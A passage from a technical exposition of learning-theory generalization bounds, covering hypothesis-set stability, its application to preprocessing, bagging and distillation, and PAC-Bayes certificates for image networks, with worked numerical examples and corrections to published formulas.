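Suppose the gap exceeded some value t on more than 5% of samples. Among 119 independent samples, the largest gap would then exceed t at least 99.7% of the time, so t cannot be much above the average of the largest gap. To bound that average, the proof selects one of the samples at random, favouring large gaps, by a method from differential privacy. The selected gap is nearly the largest, but replacing one example hardly changes the selection probabilities. If ε measures that dependence, the selected gap is on average at most about 2ε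 + √e χ. Selecting a gap that is only nearly the largest costs a further (2/ε)(1/m + 2β) ln(6/δ), and the best choice of ε gives the square-root bound. (The published proof compares only about 14 samples and loses a factor of 2 in its last step. Comparing 119 restores the stated bound to within 0.3%.)

The linear bound comes from treating the two-stage procedure as one algorithm. Take two members of H_S and any point z, and replace one example in the sample with z. Each member has a partner in the new set whose loss on z is within β of its own, and the partners' losses on z differ by at most Δ_max because z is now a training example. The original losses on z therefore differ by at most 2β + Δ_max. Moving to a neighbouring sample adds at most another β, so every rule for choosing from H_S has uniform stability 3β + Δ_max. This includes the rule that always picks the member with the largest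 gap, to which Foster and colleagues apply Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 theorem.

When each hypothesis set has only one member, the square-root and linear bounds reduce to the 2018 and 2019 results, apart from constants and a small extra term, √e β, in the square-root bound.

Later work has improved the linear bound. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms*, removed one logarithm, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the remaining dependence on ln(m). They bound the moments of the gap, and Markov's inequality turns this into an explicit guarantee. For δ below 0.13, a learner with uniform stability γ has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gap of at most

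e (33γ ln(1/δ) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)).

Setting γ = 3β + Δ_max extends this to hypothesis sets and makes the original linear bound obsolete in practice. The table compares the bounds for a single predictor, with γ = β and δ = 0.05. Bounds of 1 or more are vacuous.

| m | β | McDiarmid | Square-root | Linear | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1/m | 0.037 | 0.152 | 4.3 | 0.093 |
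| 10,000 | 1/√m | 2.47 | 1.26 | 428 | 2.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/m | 0.0037 | 0.015 | 0.096 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/√m | 2.45 | 0.39 | 92 | 0.28 |

The oldest method still gives the smallest bound for very stable learners. The newer methods improve on it only when β is near 1/√m and the sample is large.

Apart from constants, uniform stability alone cannot give a better bound. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that the gap can be of order γ + 1/√m. In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructed a stable learner whose gap reaches the order of γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/m), or the range of the loss if that is smaller, with probability at least δ. The same learner does this for all δ down to exponentially small values. It is artificial, and its number of features grows exponentially with m, so a particular learner may well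 do better, but proving that requires some property of the learner besides γ. The same limit applies to hypothesis sets, since a single predictor is a one-member set.

These improvements don't help with hypothesis sets whose members disagree widely. For those, the theorem gives only the McDiarmid bound, and β still has to fall faster than 1/√m.

### The memorising rule and its variants

The memorising rule has β = 1, the worst possible value, and both 2 Rad◇ and χ_avg equal its true gap of 1. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the factor 1 + 2βm is 2,001, and the McDiarmid bound is about 78. The square-root and linear bounds are also vacuous, as any valid bound must be when the true gap is 1.

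For the learner that memorises on every other count, 2 Rad◇ is only ½, but β = 1 makes the second term very large, so the McDiarmid bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

The definition of β treats every point equally, however unlikely, so the bound is also vacuous for some learners with a small gap. The variant that errs only at points exactly 0.001 to the right of a training input has a gap of 0 with probability 1, but replacing an example changes its loss at such a point from 1 to 0, so β = 1. The rule that memorises in a region with only 10% of new inputs also has β = 1, although the Rademacher complexity of the union gave a valid bound of 0.139 for it.

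### Stability on most samples or for most random seeds

Requiring stability on every possible sample can be too strict. For example, a few extreme examples could leave a feature's spread near 0 and make rescaling very sensitive to a change in one example. Foster and colleagues define a weaker condition, in which the limit β must hold only with high probability over S, but still for every S′ that differs from S in one example. They say their bounds extend to this case by a straightforward use of the union bound.

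A union bound alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always 1. If more than half of 10,000 training inputs lie below ½, let H_S be the set of all classifiers; otherwise, let it contain only the classifier that always answers 1. Replacing one example can change this set only if 5,000 or 5,001 inputs lie below ½, which happens on fewer than 2% of samples. On all other samples, β = 0. The McDiarmid bound with β = 0 would be about 0.51, since 2 Rad◇ is about 0.50, but the largest gap is 1 on almost half of all samples.

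The rare unstable samples separate two large groups of samples with different gaps, so the gap isn't concentrated around its average. Kutin and Niyogi handle such cases with an extension of McDiarmid's inequality, which requires the probability of a large change to fall exponentially with m. Its constants are also worse, so if β is of order 1/m and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 11 times as wide as McDiarmid's for the same typical change. This argument gives no valid bound to an engineer who can show only that instability is rare, say on 1% of samples.

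Foster and colleagues treat a randomised algorithm's random choices as a seed drawn independently of the sample. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the seed makes the family of hypothesis sets β-stable. The theorem then applies to each such seed separately, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the seed and the sample together. Bagging, which trains predictors on random subsamples, fits this description.

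### Objections to the framework

Tuci and colleagues criticise hypothesis set stability for leaving out algorithmic randomness, which is essential to many stability results for stochastic gradient descent. The treatment of seeds partly addresses this, but it requires stability for each good seed, which can be a much stronger requirement than stability on average over seeds. Suppose training uses a random 100 of 10,000 examples, and replacing one of those 100 can change a loss by up to 0.1. Every seed uses some examples, so β = 0.1 for every seed. But any particular example is used for only 1% of seeds, so replacing it changes the loss at any point by at most 0.001 on average. Tuci and colleagues use this average in their own definition, random set stability, but their bounds then limit only the average gap.

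Their other objection is that nobody can compute Rad◇ in practice, because it too involves the hypothesis set for each of the 2^m patterns of exchanges. This is true of exact computation, but Rad◇ is easier to estimate than they suggest. Unlike the double-sample complexities, it is an average over patterns, so one can sample them at random. If the family is β-stable, replacing one pair of examples and its sign changes the supremum by at most β + 2/m. With β = 1/m and m = 10,000, McDiarmid's inequality then shows that the result for a single random pattern, which takes one more run of the pipeline, is at most 0.037 below Rad◇ with 95% confidence.

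But the estimate needs a real ghost sample of 10,000 further labelled examples, a computable supremum, and a proven value of β. An engineer with that many spare examples could test the final predictor on them, with a margin of 0.012 and without assuming stability. Without the spare examples, both β and Rad◇ must come from a mathematical analysis of the pipeline.

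## Applying the stability bound to normalisation, projection, bagging and distillation

Such an analysis usually takes four steps. Suppose the sample determines a transformation Φ_S of the inputs, and the learner then picks a predictor g that acts on Φ_S(x).

1. Find the sensitivity s of the transformation, which is the farthest that Φ_S(x) can move, for any input x, when one training example changes.
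2. Convert s to β. If the score changes by at most γ per unit of movement and the loss by at most μ per unit of score, the partner of g(Φ_S(x)) is g(Φ_S′(x)) with the same g, and β = μγs.
3. Bound the complexity Rad◇.
4. Add the two terms of the McDiarmid bound, 2 Rad◇ + (1 + 2βm) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

As Foster and colleagues point out, only the transformation has to be stable, not the choice of g. The examples below use μ = 1, δ = 0.05 and, unless stated otherwise, m = 10,000. The square root is then 0.0122, so with γ = 1 every extra 1/m of sensitivity adds 0.024 to the bound.

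### Centring

Suppose inputs and weights have norm at most 1, and an engineer subtracts the sample average x̄ before fitting a linear predictor w·(x − x̄). Replacing one example moves the average by at most 2/m, so β = 2/m and 1 + 2βm = 5.

To bound the complexity, we write the score as w·x + b, where b = −w·x̄ lies between −1 and 1 for every sample. The weights contribute at most 1/√m = 0.01 to the complexity, and the offset contributes at most another 0.01. The bound on the gap is therefore 2 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.0122 = 0.101. If the engineer had fixed the centre in advance, the bound would be 0.04 + 0.012 = 0.052.

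But the smaller figure also holds for the sample average, because the predictors w·x + b with b between −1 and 1 form a fixed set that contains every H_S. The stability argument is correct but gives a bound nearly twice as large. An engineer should look for a fixed set like this one before calculating β.

Stability is more useful when a nonlinear step follows the centring. Suppose the engineer feeds x − x̄ into a fixed nonlinear feature map that changes no faster than its input and has outputs of norm at most 1, and then fits weights of norm at most 1. If the number of features is unlimited, the union over all possible centres can have a complexity that never shrinks as m grows, but Rad◇ is still at most 0.02. Random exchanges between the training and ghost samples move the average only about 0.01 from the midpoint of the two sample averages, so using the midpoint as the centre adds 0.01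 to the bound on Rad◇. The midpoint doesn't depend on the signs, so the usual argument bounds the rest by 0.01. The gap bound is again 0.101 for any number of features.

### Scaling and imputation

In *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) calculate the same sensitivity s for several common preprocessing steps. They do this to measure how much privacy a pipeline loses when its preprocessing uses the private data.

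Standard scaling divides each centred feature by its standard deviation σ. For a feature between 0 and 1, one example moves both the mean and the variance by at most 1/m. If σ never falls below σ₀, the standard deviation therefore moves by at most 1/(2mσ₀), and the sensitivity is at most

s = 1/(2mσ₀³) + 1/(mσ₀).

Because of the cube, the bound becomes much looser when the spread is small. The table shows the second term of the McDiarmid bound for a predictor whose score changes no faster than the scaled feature.

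| Smallest σ | Sensitivity | Second term, m = 10,000 | Second term, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6/m | 0.159 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 36/m | 0.893 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 510/m | 12.5 (vacuous) | 1.25 (vacuous) |

Hu and colleagues get the same dependence on σ, with 2/(mσ₀³) + 2/(mσ₀) for inputs of norm at most 1. The 2 in the first term should be 4, because they allow one example to change the variance by at most 2/m, but the change can be nearly 4/m for values between −1 and 1.

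β must hold for every possible sample, so the formula applies only if σ is at least σ₀ in all of them, not just in the sample at hand. If the engineer instead divides by σ or a preset floor, whichever is larger, the formula holds for all samples with the floor as σ₀. For linear predictors, it is again simpler to convert the fitted weights back to the original units, count the threshold as one more weight, and apply the list of norm limits from structural risk minimization. That bound doesn't depend on how the engineer scaled the features.

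Min–max scaling, which maps the smallest training value to 0 and the largest to 1, has no useful sensitivity bound. Suppose the values of a feature run from 0 to 0.01, except for one example at 1. Scaling maps 0.01 to itself if that example is in the sample, and to 1 if it isn't. Consider predictors that multiply the scaled value by a weight of at most 1, with no offset. Without the example, the predictor with weight 1 outputs 1 at the input 0.01. With the example, every predictor outputs at most 0.01 there, so β is at least 0.99 for every m. Scaling by limits known beforehand, such as 0 and 255 for pixels, avoids the problem because those limits don't come from the sample.

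Robust statistics such as the median do not solve it either. If half the values are 0 and half are 1, replacing a single example can move the median from one to the other. Hu and colleagues note that filling in missing values with medians or regression predictions has no general sensitivity bound, even for bounded data. Filling them in with means has sensitivity 2/(m − p) if at most p values are missing, which is nearly the same as for centring when p is small.

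### Selecting features

Suppose the engineer scores each of 10,000 words by the fraction of the training messages it would classify correctly on its own, and keeps the ten best. As with the noise features earlier, if there is a near tie at the cut-off, replacing one message can bring in an unrelated word, so β = 1 in the worst case. If the tenth word's score exceeds the eleventh's by more than 2/m, twice the most that one message can change a score, no single replacement can change the list, so the hypothesis set stays the same.

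A much larger lead gives a guarantee without β. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least 99% every word's score on the sample is within

√( ln(2 × 10,000 / 0.01) / 20,000 ) = 0.027

of its true value. If the tenth word leads the eleventh by more than twice this, 0.054, the ten selected words must be the ten with the highest true scores. That list is unknown beforehand, but it is a fixed property of the distribution, so the standard bound for ten fixed words applies. Using the remaining 4% of the permitted failures, the VC bound adds 0.144 to the training error. Without such a lead, the engineer has to account for every possible list of ten words, which gives 0.194.

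The lead must fall between the tenth and eleventh scores, where the engineer cuts the list. Among 10,000 words, those two scores will usually differ by much less than 0.054. The engineer also has to fix the cut-off at ten in advance, or else account in the bound for choosing it after seeing where the scores drop.

### Principal components regression

Principal components regression projects the inputs onto the k directions in which they vary most and then fits a linear predictor. Foster and colleagues use it as an example of a learned feature map, with Φ_S(x) = Π_S x, where the matrix Π_S performs the projection. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

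C_S = (1/m) Σ x_i x_iᵀ,

and each eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along its direction.

If inputs have norm at most 1, replacing one example changes C_S by at most 1/m in matrix norm. A standard result on perturbed matrices then implies that the projection changes by at most 2/(mg), where g is the difference between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues of C_S.

To see why the gap matters, suppose there are two features, k = 1, and C_S has eigenvalues 0.40005 along the first axis and 0.40000 along the second. The projection keeps the first feature. Replacing an example at (1, 0) with one at (0, 1) changes the eigenvalues to 0.39995 and 0.40010, so the projection keeps the second feature instead. No predictor in the new hypothesis set is close to one that scores inputs by the first feature, so β = 1. Hu and colleagues' bound for centred data is about 12/(mg). They note that it becomes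 useless when g is of order 1/m, and that this can easily happen if the analyst chooses the wrong k or the data vary in many directions.

Now suppose the gap in the true distribution is λ. On most samples g is at least λ/2, so s is at most 4/(λm). With weights of norm at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√m, and the bound on the generalization gap is

2/√m + (1 + 8/λ) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The bound is 0.277 for λ = 0.4, 0.522 for λ = 0.2, and vacuous for λ = 0.1. Foster and colleagues obtain the same dependence on λ without explicit constants.

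Stability fails here on rare samples, but they can't invalidate the bound as they did in the earlier example. For λ = 0.2, any two samples that have g at least 0.1 and differ in j examples have projections within 20j/m of each other. We can therefore redefine the largest gap on the rare samples so that the same limit on its changes holds everywhere, and then apply McDiarmid's inequality. The rare samples have total probability below one in a million, so the correction is negligible.

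The result is still much worse than a bound that ignores the projection. A predictor w·Π_S x equals the linear predictor (Π_S w)·x, and projecting the weights cannot increase their norm. Every H_S therefore lies inside the fixed set of linear predictors with norm at most 1. The ordinary bound for that set is 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032, and it places no condition on the eigenvalues. Nearly equal eigenvalues matter for a guarantee only when no such fixed set is available, for example when a nonlinear predictor follows the projection.

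### Bagging

Bagging trains a base learner on many random subsamples and averages the resulting predictors. Foster and colleagues also let the engineer tune the averaging weights on the same training sample, as long as no weight exceeds C/k, where k is the number of subsamples and C is a constant. The calculation below uses C = 1, which makes the weights equal. It assumes m = 1,000,000 training examples, k = 1,000 subsamples of p = 100 examples each, drawn without replacement, and predictions between 0 and 1.

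For the complexity, every base predictor comes from 100 of the 2,000,000 examples in the double sample, so there are at most (2m)^p of them. The average that best matches a pattern of signs puts all its weight on one predictor, so dropping the limit on the weights gives

2 Rad◇ ≤ 2 √(2p ln(4m) / m) = 0.110.

For stability, we can treat the positions of the subsamples as drawn before the engineer sees the data. Replacing an example then affects only the subsamples that include its position, each of which has weight 1/1,000. An example appears in 0.1 subsamples on average, but the bound must hold for the most-used of the million examples. With probability above 97.5%, no example appears in more than five subsamples. If the base learner has uniform stability b, then β = 0.005b. Allowing the other 2.5% chance of failure for McDiarmid's inequality gives the second term of the bound:

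| Base stability b | Second term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 (vacuous) |
| 1 | 13.6 (vacuous) |

Foster and colleagues' printed formula gives smaller values, 0.025 for b = 0.01 and 2.4 for b = 1, but these are wrong. It implies that β is at most 0.00087b, although replacing an example in just one subsample can change the average by 0.001b. The formula omits a logarithm of m and uses an approximation that is accurate only if each example appears in many subsamples.

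With b = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.247. If the weights are exactly even, the hypothesis set contains only one predictor, so one can replace the complexity by χ_avg, which is at most β, and the bound falls to 0.137. If the engineer tunes the weights, the complexity term is needed. Allowing weights up to twice the even share doubles β and gives a bound of 0.110 + 0.273 = 0.383.

Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap vanishes as m grows "regardless of the stability" of the base learner, provided p grows more slowly than √m and k faster than p. As the table shows, this result describes only the limit. The conditions are also incomplete. Since β can't be smaller than b/k, the number of subsamples k must also grow faster than √m, which is 1,000 here.

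With equal weights, an engineer can get a useful bound even when b = 1 by comparing the average with the ideal average over all possible subsamples. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that the worst-case stability of the ideal average is at most the fraction of the data in each subsample, here 0.0001. The gap of the ideal average is therefore at most 201 × 0.00136 = 0.273. At any input, the prediction from 1,000 random subsamples differs from the ideal prediction by at most 0.016 on average. With probability 97.5%, the resulting differences in risk and training error add up to at most 0.118. The gap of the actual predictor is therefore at most 0.391, with 95% confidence, for any base learner.

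That includes the memorising rule. Each training input appears in so few subsamples that memorising its label barely changes the average prediction at that input, so the training error is close to 1 and is a reasonable estimate of the risk.

Larger subsamples lose this protection. Soloff and colleagues use the memorising rule to prove that, in general, the worst-case stability of bagging cannot be better than the sampled fraction. If each subsample contains half the data, β can be ½ and the bound is vacuous. They also prove a better bound for stability averaged over the removed example. With 10,000 examples and subsamples of half that size, removing an example moves the ideal prediction at any given input by more than 0.05 for at most about 1% of the examples, whatever the base learner. This result is useful for judging how much predictions on new inputs depend on individual examples, but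 it can't be used as β, because the exceptional example for a training input may be that input itself, as it is for the memorising rule.

### Distillation

In distillation, an engineer trains a large model, the teacher, and then a simpler one, the student, to imitate it. Let f_S be the teacher's score function, H a fixed family of possible students, and

H_S = { h in H : |h(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ρ for every input x }.

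If replacing one example changes the teacher's scores by at most β_T, then H_S has stability β_T for a 1-Lipschitz loss. Each student h in H_S has a counterpart h′ = h + f_S′ − f_S in H_S′, which is exactly as far from the new teacher f_S′ as h is from the old teacher f_S, and the scores of h and h′ differ by at most β_T. This stability holds even if the choice among the students is erratic and they differ from one another by as much as 2ρ.

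This argument requires the shifted student h′ to belong to H. Foster and colleagues assume that H lies in a vector space and contains f_S′ − f_S, but adding this difference to a student can still push its weights past a limit. If the teacher is a large network and the students are linear, the difference between two teachers usually isn't linear. When h′ falls outside H, a small change in the teacher can abruptly change the set of allowed students. Suppose the students are constant scores, the teacher's scores range from 0.3 to 0.7, and ρ = 0.2. Only the constant 0.5 is within ρ of every teacher score, and if the top of the teacher's range rises to 0.7001, no constant is.

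Two simpler bounds avoid the condition. The first is the ordinary Rademacher bound for H, which applies even if the teacher is unstable because H is a fixed set that contains every H_S. The second follows from the student's risk and training error each being within ρ of the teacher's, so the student's gap is at most 2ρ more than the teacher's. If β_T = 1/m and ρ = 0.02, the teacher's gap is at most 0.037 and the student's at most 0.077, however complex H is. The stability theorem improves on both bounds only if the students near the teacher are much less complex than H as a whole and ρ is not small.

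Distillation requires the student to be close to the teacher on every input. Foster and colleagues also consider "anti-distillation", in which a simple, stable teacher guides a student from a very rich family. The student must agree closely with the teacher on the training examples but can differ more elsewhere. They state that these hypothesis sets are as stable as the teacher and derive a bound from the square-root version of their theorem. The memorising rule is a counterexample. Suppose the correct label is always 1 and the teacher always answers 1, so the teacher doesn't change with the sample. The memorising rule agrees with the teacher on every training input, so it belongs to H_S if the permitted difference elsewhere is 1. The stated bound limits its risk to 0.088, but its risk is 1.

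The error is in choosing the shifted student as the partner. When a new example enters the sample, students must agree with the teacher there too, and the shifted student might not. The actual β is therefore roughly the difference allowed between student and teacher away from the training inputs, and the bound requires that difference to be small.

### Neural teachers and learned representations

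A neural network can be the teacher, or its top layer can supply the features for a simpler predictor. In both cases, the McDiarmid bound is useful only if β is a small multiple of 1/m.

For a learned representation, the set of predictors built from the features must be stable, but the features need not be. Retraining may swap hidden units or rotate the feature space, but if the final layer is linear and only the norm of its weights is bounded, swapping or rotating the partner's weights in the same way cancels the change. The sensitivity s therefore has to cover only the movement that remains after the best rotation.

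The complexity also needs a bound, because the union over all representations that training might produce can be very rich. Stability is enough to provide one if the loss is linear in the score, such as (1 − y·score)/2 for labels y of plus or minus 1 and scores between −1 and 1. With features and weights of norm at most 1,

2 Rad◇ ≤ √(1/m + s).

Without learned features, the random signs would cancel on average for every pair of examples. Exchanging the two examples in a pair also changes the learned features, but by at most s, so each pair contributes at most s. With s = 4/m, the complexity term is 0.022, β is 2/m, and the gap bound is 0.084. The error rate is at most twice this loss. For other losses, the engineer needs a separate argument to bound the complexity.

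Whether training is stable enough depends largely on its length. For stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses, Zhao gives a stability of 2L²/m times the sum of the step sizes, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Stability depends on the step sizes in this way because two runs on neighbouring samples differ only through the steps that use the replaced example. With L = 1 and steps of 0.01, stability stays within 2/m for at most 100 steps, so training can use at most 100 of the 10,000 examples. One full pass gives 200/m, which makes the second term of the bound 4.9. More generally, if the step size is 1/√m and the number of steps is proportional to m, stability is of order 1/√m, and the McDiarmid bound doesn't improve with more data.

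Strong convexity removes the dependence on training time. Uniform stability results of this kind go back to 2016, and *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) restates one in which stability is at most 2G²/(κm), where G bounds the size of the gradients and κ is the curvature of the loss. With G = 1 and κ = 0.5 this is 4/m, which adds 0.11 to the bound. A linear or kernel teacher with a fixed amount of regularisation can therefore qualify. These results average over the random order of the examples, so a high-probability bound still requires a proof of stability for nearly every order.

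Even the convex results can fail when a computer rounds the weights. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) shows that with more than one parameter, rounding can push two runs further apart once they have separated, although the exact updates would not. In runs of up to m steps, instability can then grow with the square of the number of steps rather than linearly.

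Ordinary neural networks have non-convex losses, and recent results for them fall short of what the theorem needs:

- *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a stability of order 1/m for networks trained with a method that clips each example's gradient to length C and adds noise. Each example then directly changes an update by at most C/m on average. But this again averages over the random batches, and the constant grows with the number of steps.
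- *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Its notion of stability is weaker than uniform stability, so one cannot use it as β.
- *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) expresses the effect of replacing one example as the sum of two quantities that one can compute for a particular training run. This can reveal that a run is unstable, but β must hold for every sample and every input.

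None of these gives an ordinary deep network a proved β as small as a few multiples of 1/m. An engineer who wants to use such a network as a teacher or feature extractor can instead train it on separate data, which makes β zero.

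## Paying for data dependence with a prior or an information term

PAC-Bayes bounds don't require a proof of stability, which ordinary deep networks lack. Before seeing the sample, the engineer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over hypotheses. After seeing it, the engineer chooses a posterior Q over the same hypotheses and makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn from Q. The bound grows with the KL divergence between the two:

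KL(Q‖P) = E_{h from Q} [ ln(Q(h) / P(h)) ].

Dupuis and colleagues quote the standard theorem, which goes back to McAllester and Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂_S(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ).

With a KL divergence of 100, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is √((100 + 8.3) / 20,000) = 0.074. If the posterior equals the prior, the term is 0.020. The theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so the engineer can choose the posterior Q by any method after studying the sample.

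### What a KL divergence costs

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to K predictors and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them. The KL divergence is then ln K, the same term as in the union bound. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, state a version for single hypotheses that adds √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). With P(h) = 1/K, this is the union bound. The PAC-Bayes theorem also contains ln(2√m), so for 1,000 predictors and 1,000 examples it adds 0.084 instead of 0.070.

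PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound when many predictors are about equally good. If the posterior spreads its probability evenly over 100 of the 1,000, the KL divergence falls from 6.9 to ln 10 = 2.3 and the added term falls to 0.069.

Suppose the prior is a normal distribution around a network's starting weights, with standard deviation σ for each weight, and the posterior is the same distribution centred on the trained weights. If training moved the weights a distance D, the KL divergence is D²/(2σ²), however many weights there are. A divergence of 100 allows a move of about 14σ. The posterior has to be spread out because the weights are continuous, and a posterior that puts all its probability on the trained weights has infinite KL divergence from this prior. The memorising rule has infinite divergence from any fixed prior. Its inputs are continuous, so it has uncountably many possible outputs,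 and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any function φ of the hypothesis and the sample:

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

Let φ = 2m(R(h) − R̂_S(h))². A hypothesis drawn from P doesn't depend on S, so the average of e^φ over samples is at most 2√m. By Markov's inequality, E_P[e^φ] is below 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. The concentration argument is needed only for hypotheses drawn independently of the sample, and the KL term accounts for the change from P to the distribution that training produces.

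Published certificates usually rely on a sharper form of the theorem. In this form, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m, where q is the training error and p is the risk. The improvement is large when errors are rare. With a training error of 1% and the figures above, this form limits the risk to 3.2%, while the square-root form limits it to 8.4%.

### Choosing the prior from data

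The KL divergence is small when the prior P already favours the predictors that training will find, so engineers would like to use data to choose P. If they use the training sample S, however, hypotheses drawn from P depend on S and the proof fails. For example, an engineer who sets P equal to Q after training gets a KL divergence of 0 and an added term of 0.020. For the memorising rule, the bound on the risk would then be 0.020, but the true risk is 1.

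One repair is to learn the prior on separate data, an approach Foster and colleagues trace to Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2012). The engineer splits the sample, trains the prior on S₁ and evaluates the bound on S₂. The posterior can use both parts. With 5,000 of the 10,000 examples in S₂, the split tightens the bound if it reduces the KL divergence from 100 to below about 46. At a divergence of 10, the added term is 0.042.

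Dziugaite and Roy (2018) instead choose the prior from the whole sample by a differentially private method, so that replacing one example changes the probability of any choice by a factor of at most e^ε. Replacing all m examples changes it by at most e^(εm), so adding εm to the KL divergence makes the bound valid. That is a lot: with ε = 0.01 and m = 10,000 it adds 100. The analysis that Dwork and colleagues developed for reusable holdouts reduces the addition to

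ε²m/2 + ε√(m ln(4/δ) / 2) + ln 2,

which is 2.7. If the KL divergence stays at 100, the added term of the bound rises only from 0.0736 to 0.0745, so any private prior that lowers the divergence by more than 2.7 is worth having. The difficulty is the noise that privacy requires. For the average of one feature between 0 and 1, noise of scale 0.01 is enough. A prior centred on millions of learned weights needs far more noise in total, and this can push it away from the weights it should favour.

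Foster and colleagues sketch a third repair in an appendix. They treat all posteriors within KL divergence μ of the data-dependent prior P_S as a data-dependent hypothesis set and apply their stability theorem to it. They leave the reader to work out the set's complexity for each kind of prior.

For example, a data-dependent prior P_S can be formed by multiplying each hypothesis's probability under a fixed prior P₀ by e^(−50 R̂_S(h)) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Replacing one of m = 10,000 examples changes any probability by a factor of at most e^0.01, so a posterior within μ = 100 of the old prior is within 100.01 of the new one. Mixing 0.01% of the new prior into the posterior brings it back within the limit and changes its average loss on any point by at most 0.0001, so β is at most 1/m. With a suitable bound on the complexity, the theorem limits the gap to 0.210. But P_S never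 exceeds P₀ by more than a factor of e^50, so every such posterior is also within 150 of P₀. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with P₀ adds only 0.089, so the fixed prior makes the stability argument unnecessary, as a fixed alternative did with centring.

### Certificates for image networks

Learning a prior on part of the data greatly changes the bounds that researchers can certify for neural networks. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results, including the 2017 bound of Dziugaite and Roy and the 2022 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The 2026 rows below come from Bazinet and colleagues, who first trained a network on part of the data and then used the rest to adjust it and compute the bound. For the compressed networks, the bound grows with the number of bits needed to describe the network, because the prior favours short descriptions.

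| Dataset | Certified predictor | Training data behind the prior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network with random weights, 2017 | None | 2.5% | 17% |
| MNIST | Network with random weights, 2026 | 20% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network, 2022 | None | – | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network, 2026 | 50% | 15.0% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network with random weights, 2026 | 60–70% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

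The networks and methods also differ between rows, so the prior doesn't account for the whole improvement. The KL divergences are better evidence of the prior's contribution. In the last row the divergence is 1.62, which adds less than 0.002 to the bound when 10,000 examples are left to compute it. If the posterior kept the prior's spread, all the weights together moved only 1.8 standard deviations after the first stage. Nearly everything the network learned was already in its prior, and the certificate is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. For the compressed CIFAR-10 network, Bazinet and colleagues say that the second stage of training improved the model only marginally, if at all.

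These certificates also apply to a network whose weights are redrawn at random, or to a compressed one, and practitioners usually deploy neither. Randomizing the weights can reduce accuracy. Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of ResNet-18, a standard image network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the noisy network's last-layer features still reached 84%.

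To certify an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the whole training set, Bazinet and colleagues took the certified substitute's error bound and added a bound on how often the two networks disagree. On CIFAR-10, the total was 28.1% with the PAC-Bayes substitute and 17.4% with a substitute trained on a random subset and tested on the remaining examples. The held-out test therefore gave the better guarantee for the network that someone would actually use.

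Göring and colleagues use no prior. They divide the training data into five folds and train a network without each fold. They use the held-out fold to measure the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier built from that network's features, and how often the classifier disagrees with the network. They use separate unlabelled inputs to measure how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. Each measurement gives a bound, and the sum of the three bounds the final network's error. This sum is 2.6% for ResNet-18 on MNIST and 12.4% for the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It is 44.6% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and for which Lotfi and colleagues had obtained a bound of 94.6% with a compressed network.

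The unlabelled inputs in these experiments were the standard test images, 10,000 of them for CIFAR-10. If their labels are also available, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound. ResNet-50's test error was 4.3%, and the inequality adds 1.2 points, giving a bound of 5.5%. The method is useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce.

Features from a model trained on other data give still smaller error bounds. Göring and colleagues use frozen features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and bound the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier at 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These are holdout bounds with about 10,000 test examples, and they assume that those examples had no influence on the features.

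### Certificates for language models

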